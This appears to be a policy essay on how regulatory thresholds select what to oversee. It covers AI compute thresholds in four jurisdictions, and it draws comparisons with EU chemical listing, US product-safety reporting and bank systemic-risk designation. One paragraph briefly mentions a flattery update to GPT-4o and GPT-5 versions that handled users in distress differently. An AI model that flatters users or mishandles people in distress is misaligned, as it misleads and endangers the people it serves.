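Consider four invented developers, each of which offers its model in all four places:

- A large firm has a state-of-the-art model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and revenue of $10 billion.
- A start-up has spent its investors' money on an equally advanced model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but has revenue of only $40 million.
- A chatbot company has 300 million users and revenue of $900 million. Its model took 4 × 10²⁴ operations.
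- A small firm has distilled a frontier model into a model of its own that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Its revenue is $5 million.

| Developer | EU systemic-risk duties | California | New York, from January 2027 | South Korea's safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Full duties | Full duties | Yes, if the possible harm is broad and serious |
| Start-up with a huge model | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Basic duties | Basic duties, with weak enforcement | Yes, if the possible harm is broad and serious |
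| Popular chatbot | Only if the Commission designates its model | None | None | None |
| Distilled model | Only if the Commission designates it | None | None | None |

The chatbot company easily exceeds California's revenue condition, but its revenue doesn't matter because it fails the compute condition. The start-up meets the compute condition but not the revenue condition, so California requires it to report incidents but not to publish a plan for preventing them, even though its model could be as dangerous as the large firm's.

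The distilled model stays below the threshold because the laws do not generally add the larger model's training to the smaller one's. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later changes that a developer makes to an existing model. If the small firm had adapted a frontier model, the 10²⁶ operations used to train that model would apparently count. Training a new model on the frontier model's answers avoids this, though customers might not notice much difference between the two models. The EU does count computation used to generate training data, but this adds little, since a model with 500 billion parameters needs only about 10²² operations to write 10 billion tokens.

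South Korea has had trouble with the same boundary. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a company that substantially modifies a model, for example by retraining at least a third of its parameters, may take on the developer's duties. BSA complains that such a company would have to assess risks from original training it never saw, while the original developer might have no duties because its model alone was below the threshold.

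### How well compute tracks capability and risk

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A model could then fall below California's threshold and still be as dangerous as the models the legislature meant to cover.

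The Chinese company DeepSeek released one example, R1, in January 2025. It had trained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters used for each token. By the formula above, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 with comparatively little further training. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which was then among the best models in the world.

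DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the same competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On graduate-level science questions, they scored about the same (49.1% and 49.9%). Distillation can transfer some abilities far better than others, so a small model that is excellent at mathematics may still lack the knowledge to help with a weapon.

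These results concern capability, and compute is probably even less closely connected to user harm. OpenAI did not publish the compute for the two versions of GPT-5 that responded so differently to users in distress, but neither that update nor the flattery update to GPT-4o is likely to have added much to the model's total compute. A compute threshold would have treated the better and worse versions alike.

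A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Many of them will be ordinary by then. A threshold that moved with the largest training run so far would select a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. It would also stop covering older models that are just as dangerous as before, which makes sense only if society has adapted to them.

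ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls compute thresholds "blunt" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and prefers oversight based on how systems perform. But someone has to decide which systems to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. Regulators can use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then set safeguards based on the test results. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, few enough for a small agency to examine. The filter is good at finding models that may have new and dangerous abilities, which is what the California legislature mainly wanted.

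Whether a first filter is safe depends on what happens to the models it excludes. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above that threshold can rebut the presumption that it does. California, New York and South Korea require models to meet a compute threshold, so a model below it isn't covered, however wide its reach or strong the evidence of harm.

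### Powers to reach models below the threshold

The EU therefore has the only catch-all clause among these four tests. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used it to designate a model. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The Commission must update the compute threshold when technical progress requires it, but the threshold in the text was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

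California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend any changes to the legislature, which decides whether to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law. New York's new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, but the state's Act does not expressly let it add developers that fall below the thresholds.

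South Korea can change its compute threshold by decree, which is faster than amending the Act. BSA expects a study group that the government set up in March 2026 to consider whether compute is still a suitable criterion. The Act also has a separate category, "high-impact" AI, which covers uses in listed areas such as healthcare and hiring. A catch-all clause allows a presidential decree to add any other area with a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights (CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*). The government could use this clause to add companionship or entertainment, whereas the European Commission cannot add a new area to Annex III by itself. But Min points out in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the ministry chose not to add any areas in its draft decree of September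 2025.

Korean legislators have proposed a catch-all for models as well. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes an August 2026 bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. The bill's sponsors are concerned with national security, public safety and cyberattacks on infrastructure, so the government would probably use the power on a small model with strong hacking abilities before it considered one that provides companionship well.

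## Dangerous products and persistent chemicals

The catch-all that Korean legislators have proposed for AI models resembles one that REACH, the EU's chemicals law, has had since 2006. REACH also has strict conjunctive triggers, so we can see what happened when a worrying chemical failed one of their conditions. Under American product safety law, by contrast, a firm must report a product if any one of several findings applies. That trigger has also missed dangerous products, for different reasons.

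### Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic

Under REACH, a chemical can qualify as a "substance of very high concern" by any one of six routes. Three cover chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction. The fourth requires a chemical to be persistent, bioaccumulative *and* toxic (PBT), and the fifth requires it to be very persistent *and* very bioaccumulative. The sixth is a catch-all clause. REACH therefore uses OR between the routes and AND within some of them.

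The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) copied the PBT criteria from REACH into the EU's law on chemical labels. A substance must meet all three:

- Persistence: half of it takes more than 60 days to break down in sea water, 40 days in fresh or estuarine water, 180 days in marine sediment, or 120 days in freshwater sediment or soil. Exceeding any one of these limits is enough.
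- Bioaccumulation: its concentration in aquatic species is more than 2,000 times its concentration in the water around them. This ratio is the bioconcentration factor.
- Toxicity: the highest concentration that has no long-term effect on aquatic life is below 0.01 milligrams per litre, or the substance belongs to certain official hazard classes, such as those for cancer or for organ damage after repeated exposure.

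The fifth route does not require toxicity, but it raises the bioconcentration factor to 5,000 and some of the persistence limits.

Combining these conditions makes sense. A toxic chemical that breaks down in a day does limited damage once a factory stops releasing it, and many materials are useful because they last. A chemical that lasts, builds up in animals and poisons them is much worse, because it can keep doing harm for decades after the last release. The Commission decided against adding a looser category for suspected PBT substances, which it thought would lead to "overclassification".

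### A chemical that stays in the water

HFPO-DA is a fluorinated chemical best known from GenX, a technology for making non-stick coatings. According to Food Packaging Forum (2022), GenX chemicals replaced PFOA, an older fluorinated chemical that the EU had found to be PBT and listed in 2013. It is unclear whether a firm chose HFPO-DA to escape the trigger by failing one of its conditions. HFPO-DA reached the EU market in 2012, a year before PFOA's listing, and manufacturers had other reasons to abandon PFOA.

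The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assessed the replacement, HFPO-DA, in its *Member State Committee Support Document* (2019). ECHA did not formally decide whether HFPO-DA is PBT, but we can compare the document's data with the criteria.

| Condition | Evidence on HFPO-DA | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | No biological breakdown in tests | Yes, "by far" |
| Bioaccumulative | Bioconcentration factors of about 30 or less in carp, against a threshold of 2,000 | Not on the fish data |
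| Toxic | Damage to the liver, kidneys, blood and immune system in rats and mice | Arguably |

Whether HFPO-DA meets the toxicity condition depends on how officials classify the organ damage. The company that registered the chemical put it in a class that would satisfy the condition, while the Dutch authorities thought the liver effects were borderline. So HFPO-DA falls outside the criteria for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals mainly because it doesn't build up in fish.

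Fish may be a poor guide to whether fluorinated chemicals like PFOA accumulate in people. These chemicals mainly bind to proteins, whereas most of the chemicals that regulators had in mind dissolve in fat. The amount of PFOA in the body halves within hours or weeks in rodents and monkeys, but takes 3.8 years to halve in humans. ECHA did not know how long this takes for HFPO-DA in humans and left open whether the chemical accumulates in them.

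Even if people excrete HFPO-DA quickly, they can keep taking it in through drinking water. The chemical dissolves easily and hardly sticks to soil, so water carries it a long way. In 2013, researchers found 400 to 500 nanograms per litre in drinking water taken from a North Carolina river 90 miles downstream of a factory. After the factory cut its emissions in 2017, the level there fell from over 700 nanograms per litre to between 40 and 50. Dutch tap water contained up to 30 nanograms per litre. Ordinary treatment removed little of the chemical. More advanced filtration could work but would turn a quarter of the water into waste and cost about €1 per cubic metre, or €100 a year for a household that uses 100 cubic metres.

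A simple calculation shows both why bioaccumulation matters and why it isn't the only thing that matters. If a person absorbs the same amount of a chemical every day, the amount in the body eventually levels off at:

*daily intake × half-life ÷ 0.69*

Suppose someone drinks two litres of water a day containing 30 nanograms of a chemical per litre, and absorbs all 60 nanograms. If the body takes two days to remove half of the chemical, the amount in the body levels off at about 170 nanograms. With PFOA's half-life of 3.8 years, it would level off at about 120,000 nanograms. The bioaccumulative chemical is far worse at the same concentration, which supports having the bioaccumulation condition. But the smaller amount also remains in the body as long as the water stays contaminated, and it rises in proportion to the concentration in the water.

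Persistent chemicals are likely to build up in the environment as emissions continue. ECHA cites a model in which steady emissions of a chemical with a half-life of two days reach a stable concentration after 20 days. With a half-life of 2,000 days, the concentration keeps rising for 33 to 48 years. By the time researchers can see serious effects, a large stock of the chemical may already be in rivers and groundwater. Each person's dose may be tiny, like the individual risk from a social media feed, but many people could be exposed because nearly everyone drinks water.

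### The equivalent-concern clause

The authorities were still able to list HFPO-DA through the sixth route, Article 57(f) of REACH. It covers substances with "probable serious effects" on health or the environment that raise an "equivalent level of concern" to those on the other five routes.

This catch-all clause is conjunctive too. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Chemours Netherlands v ECHA* (2023) that a substance must have probable serious effects *and* that those effects must cause equivalent concern. The first condition depends on the substance's own properties, but the second is much more flexible. The General Court of the European Union explained in *Chemours Netherlands BV v European Chemicals Agency* (2022) that the agency may consider the difficulty of setting a safe dose, public concern and the number of people affected. A regulator can therefore take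 account of aggregate harm, which none of the three PBT criteria measures.

ECHA combined several concerns about HFPO-DA: its persistence, its spread through water, the difficulty of removing it, and its effects on animals. It accepted that none of them might be enough "in isolation". In that respect the assessment resembled a scoring trigger, although ECHA did not assign points or set a cut-off.

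The procedure was quick once it began. The Netherlands submitted its proposal on 6 March 2019. A committee of member states agreed unanimously in June, and the agency added HFPO-DA to its candidate list on 16 July, just over four months after the proposal. But by then the chemical had been on the EU market for seven years, and the agency had needed a 134-page document to make its case.

Once a substance is listed, a supplier must tell business customers if a product contains more than 0.1% of it by weight, and must tell consumers who ask. Firms can still use the substance, and need permission only if the EU later moves it to a second list.

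### Chemours' objections

Chemours, which imports and supplies a form of HFPO-DA in the EU, asked the General Court to annul the listing. REACH sets criteria for persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity, and Chemours argued that ECHA could not use properties covered by those criteria under the catch-all clause, because doing so bypassed the legislature's thresholds. It made a similar argument about reproductive harm, since the effects on young rats and mice did not meet the threshold for official classification.

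The General Court rejected both arguments in February 2022. It held that the agency may count a property such as persistence even when the substance does not meet the other PBT criteria, and that an official hazard class is relevant but not decisive. The clause exists for substances that do not meet the ordinary criteria, so the opposite ruling would have made it nearly useless.

Chemours also objected that ECHA had relied on effects nobody had yet discovered. Any chemical might have unknown effects, so ECHA's argument could justify listing almost any chemical. The court replied that ECHA had based its concern on particular properties of HFPO-DA, which lead to continuous and growing exposure, and had raised it in addition to effects already seen in animals. That reply limits the argument to persistent chemicals, which still include a great many substances.

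The company argued that emissions from its own factory showed that firms could control releases. The court held that the agency did not have to consider this, and noted that monitoring pointed to scattered sources as well as the known factories. Chemours appealed, arguing among other things that toxicologists call an effect irreversible only if organs fail to recover after exposure stops. ECHA had treated some reversible effects as irreversible because exposure would continue. The Court of Justice accepted the agency's approach and dismissed the appeal on 9 November 2023. ClientEarth (2023), an environmental law group that had intervened on the agency's side, welcomed the result.

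These rulings establish that the clause is broad, but they are weaker evidence of how dangerous HFPO-DA is, because the judges only had to decide whether the agency had made a "manifest error". Firms also had little certainty until the litigation ended, more than four years after the listing. Laboratory tests can show a manufacturer whether a chemical exceeds a bioconcentration factor of 2,000, but not whether regulators will judge it to be of equivalent concern.

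Companies are still litigating over the clause. Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms ECHA's decision identifying melamine* reports that in July 2025 the court upheld another REACH listing, which several companies that make or use melamine had challenged. ECHA had made its decision two and a half years earlier.

### Mobility as an alternative to bioaccumulation

The European Commission turned this experience into general criteria in a regulation published in March 2023, which added to the labelling law a hazard class for substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT) or very persistent and very mobile (vPvM). The Commission's reasons closely match the case against HFPO-DA: such substances get into drinking water, travel long distances, often pass through treatment plants and are difficult to remove from the environment.

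The test for mobility compares how much of a chemical sticks to organic matter in soil with how much stays in the water. The ratio is expressed as a logarithm, log Koc. A substance is classed as mobile if its log Koc is below 3, a ratio below 1,000, and as very mobile if it is below 2. HFPO-DA has a log Koc of 1.1, a ratio of about 13. It therefore appears to qualify as very persistent and very mobile, regardless of how toxic it is.

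The Commission kept the conjunctive structure and made mobility an alternative to bioaccumulation:

*(persistent AND toxic AND (bioaccumulative OR mobile)) OR (very persistent AND (very bioaccumulative OR very mobile))*

This change is modest. It still excludes persistent chemicals that neither accumulate nor move through water, so the Commission has avoided most of the false alarms that a test of persistence alone would raise. But the criteria still miss some chemicals that come close to both limits. For example, a persistent, toxic chemical with a bioconcentration factor of 1,500 and a log Koc of 3.5 meets neither the accumulation nor the mobility criterion. The German environment agency's *The final PMT/vPvM criteria after public consultation* had earlier proposed a broader log Koc limit of 4, which would have included it.

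The new classes also take effect slowly and do less than they may seem to. New substances had to comply from May 2025, and substances already on the market from November 2026, 14 years after HFPO-DA arrived. Mixtures already on sale have until May 2028. The regulation changed the law on classification and labels but did not add mobility to the routes in REACH for listing a substance of very high concern, so a regulator who wants to list a mobile chemical may still need the catch-all clause.

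### Any one finding is enough

In the United States, section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers everything from toasters to cots. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if it obtains information that reasonably supports any one of these findings:

- The product breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has relied.
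- It breaks another rule, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces.
- It has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard.
- It creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The duty does not depend on the product's sector or how dangerous people think it is. A firm must report within 24 hours of obtaining such information. If it isn't sure, it can investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days.

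A defect creates a substantial product hazard if it poses a substantial risk of injury to the public because of the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk, or some other reason. Here too, the factors are alternatives. One defective product can be enough if it could seriously injure someone, and a small risk per product can become substantial when many are sold. If one faulty lamp in 100,000 starts a dangerous fire, a firm that has sold 500 will probably never see a fire, while one that has sold five million should expect about 50.

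On paper, this trigger has few of the weaknesses of a conjunctive one. A firm can't escape it by calling a product entertainment, and the number of people a product reaches counts towards the risk. It also requires only a report, which is far less burdensome than the duties on high-risk AI systems, so false alarms do less damage. The difficulty is that the firm itself usually decides whether one of the findings applies.

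### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price, a toy company owned by Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play in 2009. It was a soft, rocking seat in which a baby slept at an angle of about 30 degrees. Parents liked it because babies who cried in a flat cot often fell asleep in it. Paediatricians recommend that babies sleep on a firm, flat surface. On a slope, a baby's head can fall forward and block the airway, and a baby who rolls over may be unable to breathe.

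Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million of them. The public learned of the deaths mostly within a single week, almost ten years after the product's launch:

| Date | Event | Deaths linked to the product |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2019 | CPSC and Fisher-Price warn parents to stop using it once a baby can roll over | 10 since 2015 |
| 8 April 2019 | *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, publishes an investigation | At least 32 |
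| 12 April 2019 | Fisher-Price recalls all 4.7 million | More than 30 |
| January 2023 | CPSC and Fisher-Price repeat the recall | About 100 |

The first figure was low because it covered only babies at least three months old who had rolled over while unrestrained. The last figure includes at least eight deaths that happened after the recall and many earlier deaths that nobody had reported before the recall. Fisher-Price says that in some cases it could not confirm the circumstances, or even that the product was a Rock 'n Play.

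A hundred deaths among 4.7 million products is about one for every 47,000 sold. Most parents who used the sleeper had no trouble with it and would have had no reason to think it dangerous. The sleeper also may not have caused all of these deaths. About 3,400 babies die suddenly and unexpectedly in the United States each year, many of them in ordinary cots or adult beds, so some of the hundred would probably have died anyway.

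This uncertainty makes it easy for a firm to misjudge its own product. When a baby died, Fisher-Price could point to an unfastened strap, a blanket or an illness. Each explanation might be reasonable, but together they could hide a pattern that would alarm an outsider with all the records. The first two findings in section 15(b) helped little, because the sleeper broadly followed a voluntary industry standard that allowed slopes of up to 30 degrees. That left the two findings that depend most on judgement. Fisher-Price was still defending the sleeper's safety when it announced the recall.

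In October 2019, too late for these parents, researchers working for the CPSC concluded that none of the inclined sleepers they had tested was safe for infant sleep. In 2022, Congress banned sleepers with a slope of more than 10 degrees.

Missing reports were not the only cause of the delay. *Consumer Reports* built its investigation partly on the CPSC's own data, so the agency already knew about many of the deaths. Even after it receives a section 15(b) report, the agency still has to investigate and usually persuade the firm to agree to a recall, because forcing one requires legal proceedings that can last for years.

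### Restricted disclosure

*Consumer Reports* obtained the crucial data because the CPSC accidentally sent it incident records without removing the product names, so its reporters could see how many deaths involved the Rock 'n Play. Section 6(b) of the same Act restricts what the CPSC can publish about a product when the public could identify the manufacturer. The agency must usually notify the manufacturer, give it time to comment and take reasonable steps to check that the information is accurate and fair. The limits are tighter for information a firm submits in a section 15(b) report.

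The restrictions protect firms from false rumours, since a rumour that a cot kills babies could ruin a small manufacturer. Firms may also report more willingly if their reports won't be made public straight away. Since 2011 the CPSC has run a public database of complaints, to which section 6(b) does not apply. But confidentiality removes the main check on a firm that judges its product too favourably. Parents, doctors and competitors cannot challenge a decision they don't know about, and the parents of one baby who died in a sleeper had no easy way of finding other parents whose babies had died the same way.

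### Late reports and small penalties

In December 2018, Peloton began to receive reports of people and objects being pulled under the back of its Tread+ treadmill. It did not report the problem to the CPSC until March 2021, when it knew of more than 150 incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. In 2023 it agreed to pay a civil penalty of about $19 million, partly for the late report and partly for distributing treadmills after the recall.

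The law caps the civil penalty for a related series of violations at $17.15 million. This may deter a small firm, but U.S. House committee investigators found in 2021 that the Rock 'n Play had brought in at least $200 million. A penalty at today's cap would be less than 9% of that. A firm that expects an early report to end sales of a popular product may have more to lose by reporting than by waiting, especially if it thinks the deaths will turn out to be coincidences. Firms that deliberately conceal a danger can also face criminal charges and lawsuits from victims, so they risk more than the civil penalty.

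Recalls also fail to reach many owners. The CPSC announces a few hundred recalls in a typical year, but data it presented in 2017 suggested that firms had fixed, replaced or refunded only about 6% of the recalled products already in consumers' hands. Families give baby products to friends or sell them second-hand, and the next owner may never hear of the recall. An early report is therefore especially important for a product like the sleeper, because it can stop sales before millions of units are in people's homes.

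A reporting duty that applies to nearly every consumer product also depends on an agency that can handle the reports. The CPSC had a budget of about $151 million in 2024 to cover thousands of kinds of product. In May 2025 President Trump removed three of its commissioners, and by that September only one of the five seats was filled. The administration also proposed moving the agency's work into the health department. None of this changed the wording of section 15(b), but a firm deciding whether to report a doubtful case may reasonably wonder how closely the agency will examine its decision.

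## Which banks count as systemically important

A financial firm is systemically important if its failure would damage the financial system beyond the firm's own creditors. Unlike a faulty baby sleeper, which endangers the families who own it, a failing bank can also hurt people who never had an account there.

When a firm collapses, the damage can spread in several ways. If it owes ten banks $5 billion each, those banks lose money and cut back their own lending. If it sells $100 billion of bonds in a hurry, the price falls and other holders lose money too. If it handles a third of a country's card payments, shops might be unable to take those payments until a rival steps in. Its collapse may also frighten the customers of similar firms into withdrawing their money.

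Regulators try to identify systemically important banks before they fail, so they can supervise them more closely and require them to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

### A screen for firms other than banks

Several firms that spread the 2008 financial crisis, such as Lehman Brothers, were not ordinary banks and escaped the supervision that ordinary banks faced. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. FSOC can designate a nonbank, such as an insurer or a finance company, as systemically important, which puts it under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

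The Council couldn't study every nonbank in depth. FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) therefore set out a first-stage screen, which selected firms with at least $50 billion in assets *and* at least one of the following:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps on the firm, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults
- $3.5 billion of liabilities on derivatives
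- $20 billion of debt
- assets worth 15 times its equity
- debt due within a year worth 10% of its assets.

A firm had to be large and also fragile or entangled with other firms in at least one way. A firm with $45 billion in assets and $1 billion in equity would have been too small to meet the criteria, even though a loss of just over 2% on its assets would wipe out its equity.

Some firms and trade groups wanted the Council to require that a firm meet two of the five further thresholds. The Council kept the requirement at one because the screen led only to closer review. It also considered weighting the measures, as a scoring trigger does, but decided that plain thresholds were more transparent and relied less on subjective assumptions. With plain thresholds, a firm could predict the result from its own accounts.

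The Council tested the thresholds on firms that got into trouble in 2007 and 2008. The debt threshold would have caught Bear Stearns, Countrywide and Lehman Brothers. The leverage threshold would have caught those three and IndyMac, a mortgage lender. But IndyMac had only about $32 billion in assets when it failed, so it would not have met the $50 billion condition. The Council described these tests one threshold at a time, which doesn't show how well the combined screen would have worked.

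A catch-all clause let the Council review any nonbank, regardless of its figures. This mattered most for hedge funds and private equity firms, about which regulators had little data. The Council could also consider the combined risk of separate funds run by the same manager, so a manager could not easily avoid review by splitting a fund.

Insurers and asset managers argued that their industries did not threaten financial stability and that the Council should generally leave them alone. The Council refused to exempt any industry, so a firm could not avoid review merely because people thought its line of business was safe. Many low-stakes AI systems do avoid the EU's high-risk list because people think their domains are safe.

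According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC poised to begin nonbank SIFI designations following release of final rule*, the Council estimated that fewer than 50 nonbanks met the thresholds. In 2013 and 2014 it designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital.

### What replaced the screen

None of the four is still designated. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal court overturned its designation because the Council had counted the benefits of designation but not the costs to MetLife. The Council released GE Capital that year, after the company had sold most of its business, and released AIG and Prudential by October 2018.

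A year later the Council abolished the screen. In FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2019), it explained that the screen had confused firms and the public and did not fit its new approach. It would now begin with risky activities across a whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It expected to consider individual firms only in rare cases. In effect, designation required:

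*a threat to financial stability AND no adequate solution through existing regulators AND benefits that justify the costs*

There is a good argument for starting with activities. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), one concern was that a designated company bears extra costs that its rivals avoid while selling the same products. If customers then switch to those rivals, the risk moves to the rivals too.

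The cost-benefit condition was more controversial, because the Council would have to estimate how likely a firm was to get into trouble. Critics said that nobody could estimate this accurately and that having to try would be a serious barrier to designation. Suppose a firm's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of collapse at a cost of $300 million a year. If that chance is 1% a year, designation is worth $2.5 billion a year, far more than it costs. If the chance is 0.1%, designation is worth only $250 million a year, and the firm would not be designated. Few people could say with confidence whether 1% or 0.1% is right for a particular insurer.

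In 2023 the Council changed its guidance again. It dropped the cost-benefit condition, as the law firm Venable describes in *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023), and the requirement to try an activities-based approach first. In the summer of 2025, business groups asked the Treasury secretary to repeal this guidance, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

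In March 2026, the Council proposed restoring most of the 2019 approach, including the cost-benefit condition (Federal Register, 2026). The proposal would also raise the bar for what counts as a threat, from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to an impairment that could inflict "severe damage" on the economy. The Council would also treat burdensome regulation as a possible risk to stability, because it could slow economic growth.

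The Council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on it at the September meeting.

The wording may matter less than the Council's willingness to act. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), conducted by inspectors general from the member agencies, covers December 2019 to July 2024. The Council selected no companies for designation in that time, and its designations committee, which was supposed to meet every quarter, never met. The strict 2019 guidance applied for most of the period, but the result was the same in the last few months, under the looser 2023 version.

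The auditors noted that two other committees were watching for threats, and the member agencies told the auditors that the Council could do its job without these meetings. The agencies may be right. We cannot tell from an empty list whether no nonbank was dangerous enough or whether the Council set its threshold too high.

### Size tiers for American banks

The Dodd-Frank Act applied stricter standards to banks based on size alone, covering any bank holding company (a bank's parent company) with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised this threshold to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply stricter standards to companies with $100 billion to $250 billion to protect financial stability or the company's own soundness. The Fed used that power in 2019 when it sorted large banking companies into four categories.

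| Category | Which companies it covers |
|---|---|
| I | American banks on the list of global systemically important banks |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or at least $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other companies with at least $100 billion in assets |

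The alternative criteria in Categories II and III apply only to companies with at least $100 billion in assets, so this trigger is also nested. Category I has the strictest rules and Category IV the lightest.

#### Why Congress raised the threshold

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, because a bank needs roughly the same kind of software, lawyers and risk models whether it is large or enormous. Suppose these cost $20 million a year and banks earn 1% on their assets. A bank with $60 billion in assets would spend over 3% of its earnings on them, while one with $3 trillion would spend less than 0.1%. The smaller bank may respond by lending less, charging more or selling itself to a bigger competitor, which would leave the system more concentrated.

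Size is also a crude measure of danger. A $60 billion bank that takes local deposits and lends to farms and shops is unlikely to bring down others. Even Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the 2010 law is named after, came to think $50 billion was too low. A single cutoff at that level also gave a bank with $49 billion a strong reason to stop growing.

Inflation explains little of the increase. American consumer prices rose about 15% between 2010 and 2018, which would have justified a threshold of about $58 billion. In 2012 the Council considered and rejected automatic adjustments for its own screen, because an index might produce a threshold that no longer indicated a threat. The rise to $250 billion reflected a judgement that banks below that size rarely endanger the system.

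### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tested that judgement five years later. It held deposits for technology start-ups and their investors, and its parent's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to about $212 billion at the end of 2022. That put it in Category IV, $38 billion below the main threshold. Several rules for larger banks therefore did not apply:

- It did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.
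- It would not have faced its first Fed stress test, a simulation of how a bank would fare in a severe recession, until 2024.
- It could ignore unrealised losses on the bonds it might sell when it calculated its capital.

A Category IV company must meet a version of the liquidity ratio if it has at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding, which is mostly loans from other financial firms and big investors. This condition reflects the 2008 crisis, when such lenders withdrew their funding. SVB relied instead on deposits, which regulators generally regard as more stable. But 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to start-ups whose investors knew one another.

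#### The run and the emergency finding

When interest rates rose in 2022, SVB's bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of them at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the two-day total to over 80% of its deposits at the end of 2022. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

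Normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, must deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least, even if customers with larger deposits lose money. For an exception, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must support it, and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must find that the usual approach would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Both boards and the secretary had agreed by 12 March. The exception covered SVB and Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets, and allowed the FDIC to protect all their depositors.

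Officials thus treated a bank as systemic even though it had been too small for the strictest rules four days earlier. First Republic Bank, with about $229 billion in assets, failed on 1 May. The Fed's four categories had not applied to Signature or First Republic because neither had a holding company.

The emergency finding does not prove that SVB was systemically important on its own. Many banks had similar losses on their bonds that spring, and depositors were nervous. If SVB had failed in a calmer year, depositors at other banks might have taken little notice. But a size threshold cannot change with how nervous depositors are, so a regulator who wants to be ready for a bad year must accept a threshold that also flags more banks whose failure would not usually threaten the system.

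#### Were the thresholds to blame?

The Fed published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* in April 2023, under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed SVB's managers first, for failing to control basic risks. It also blamed the Fed's own supervisors, who had been slow to see how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks.

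Barr's review also said that the 2019 rules and a change in the culture of supervision had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. It estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the full liquidity ratio in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023.

Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, disagreed. In speeches that year she pointed out that one board member had produced the review, and argued that the failure came from poor management and supervision rather than the 2019 thresholds. Supervisors already had the power to act on what they had found.

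Some of the evidence supports her. The Fed's 2022 stress test assumed a recession with falling interest rates, so it would probably have missed a bank endangered by rising ones. About $15 billion of SVB's unrealised losses, almost as much as its equity, were on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and even the largest banks can leave such losses out of their capital. Meeting a ratio designed for 30 days of stress could not be expected to save any bank that lost four-fifths of its deposits in two days.

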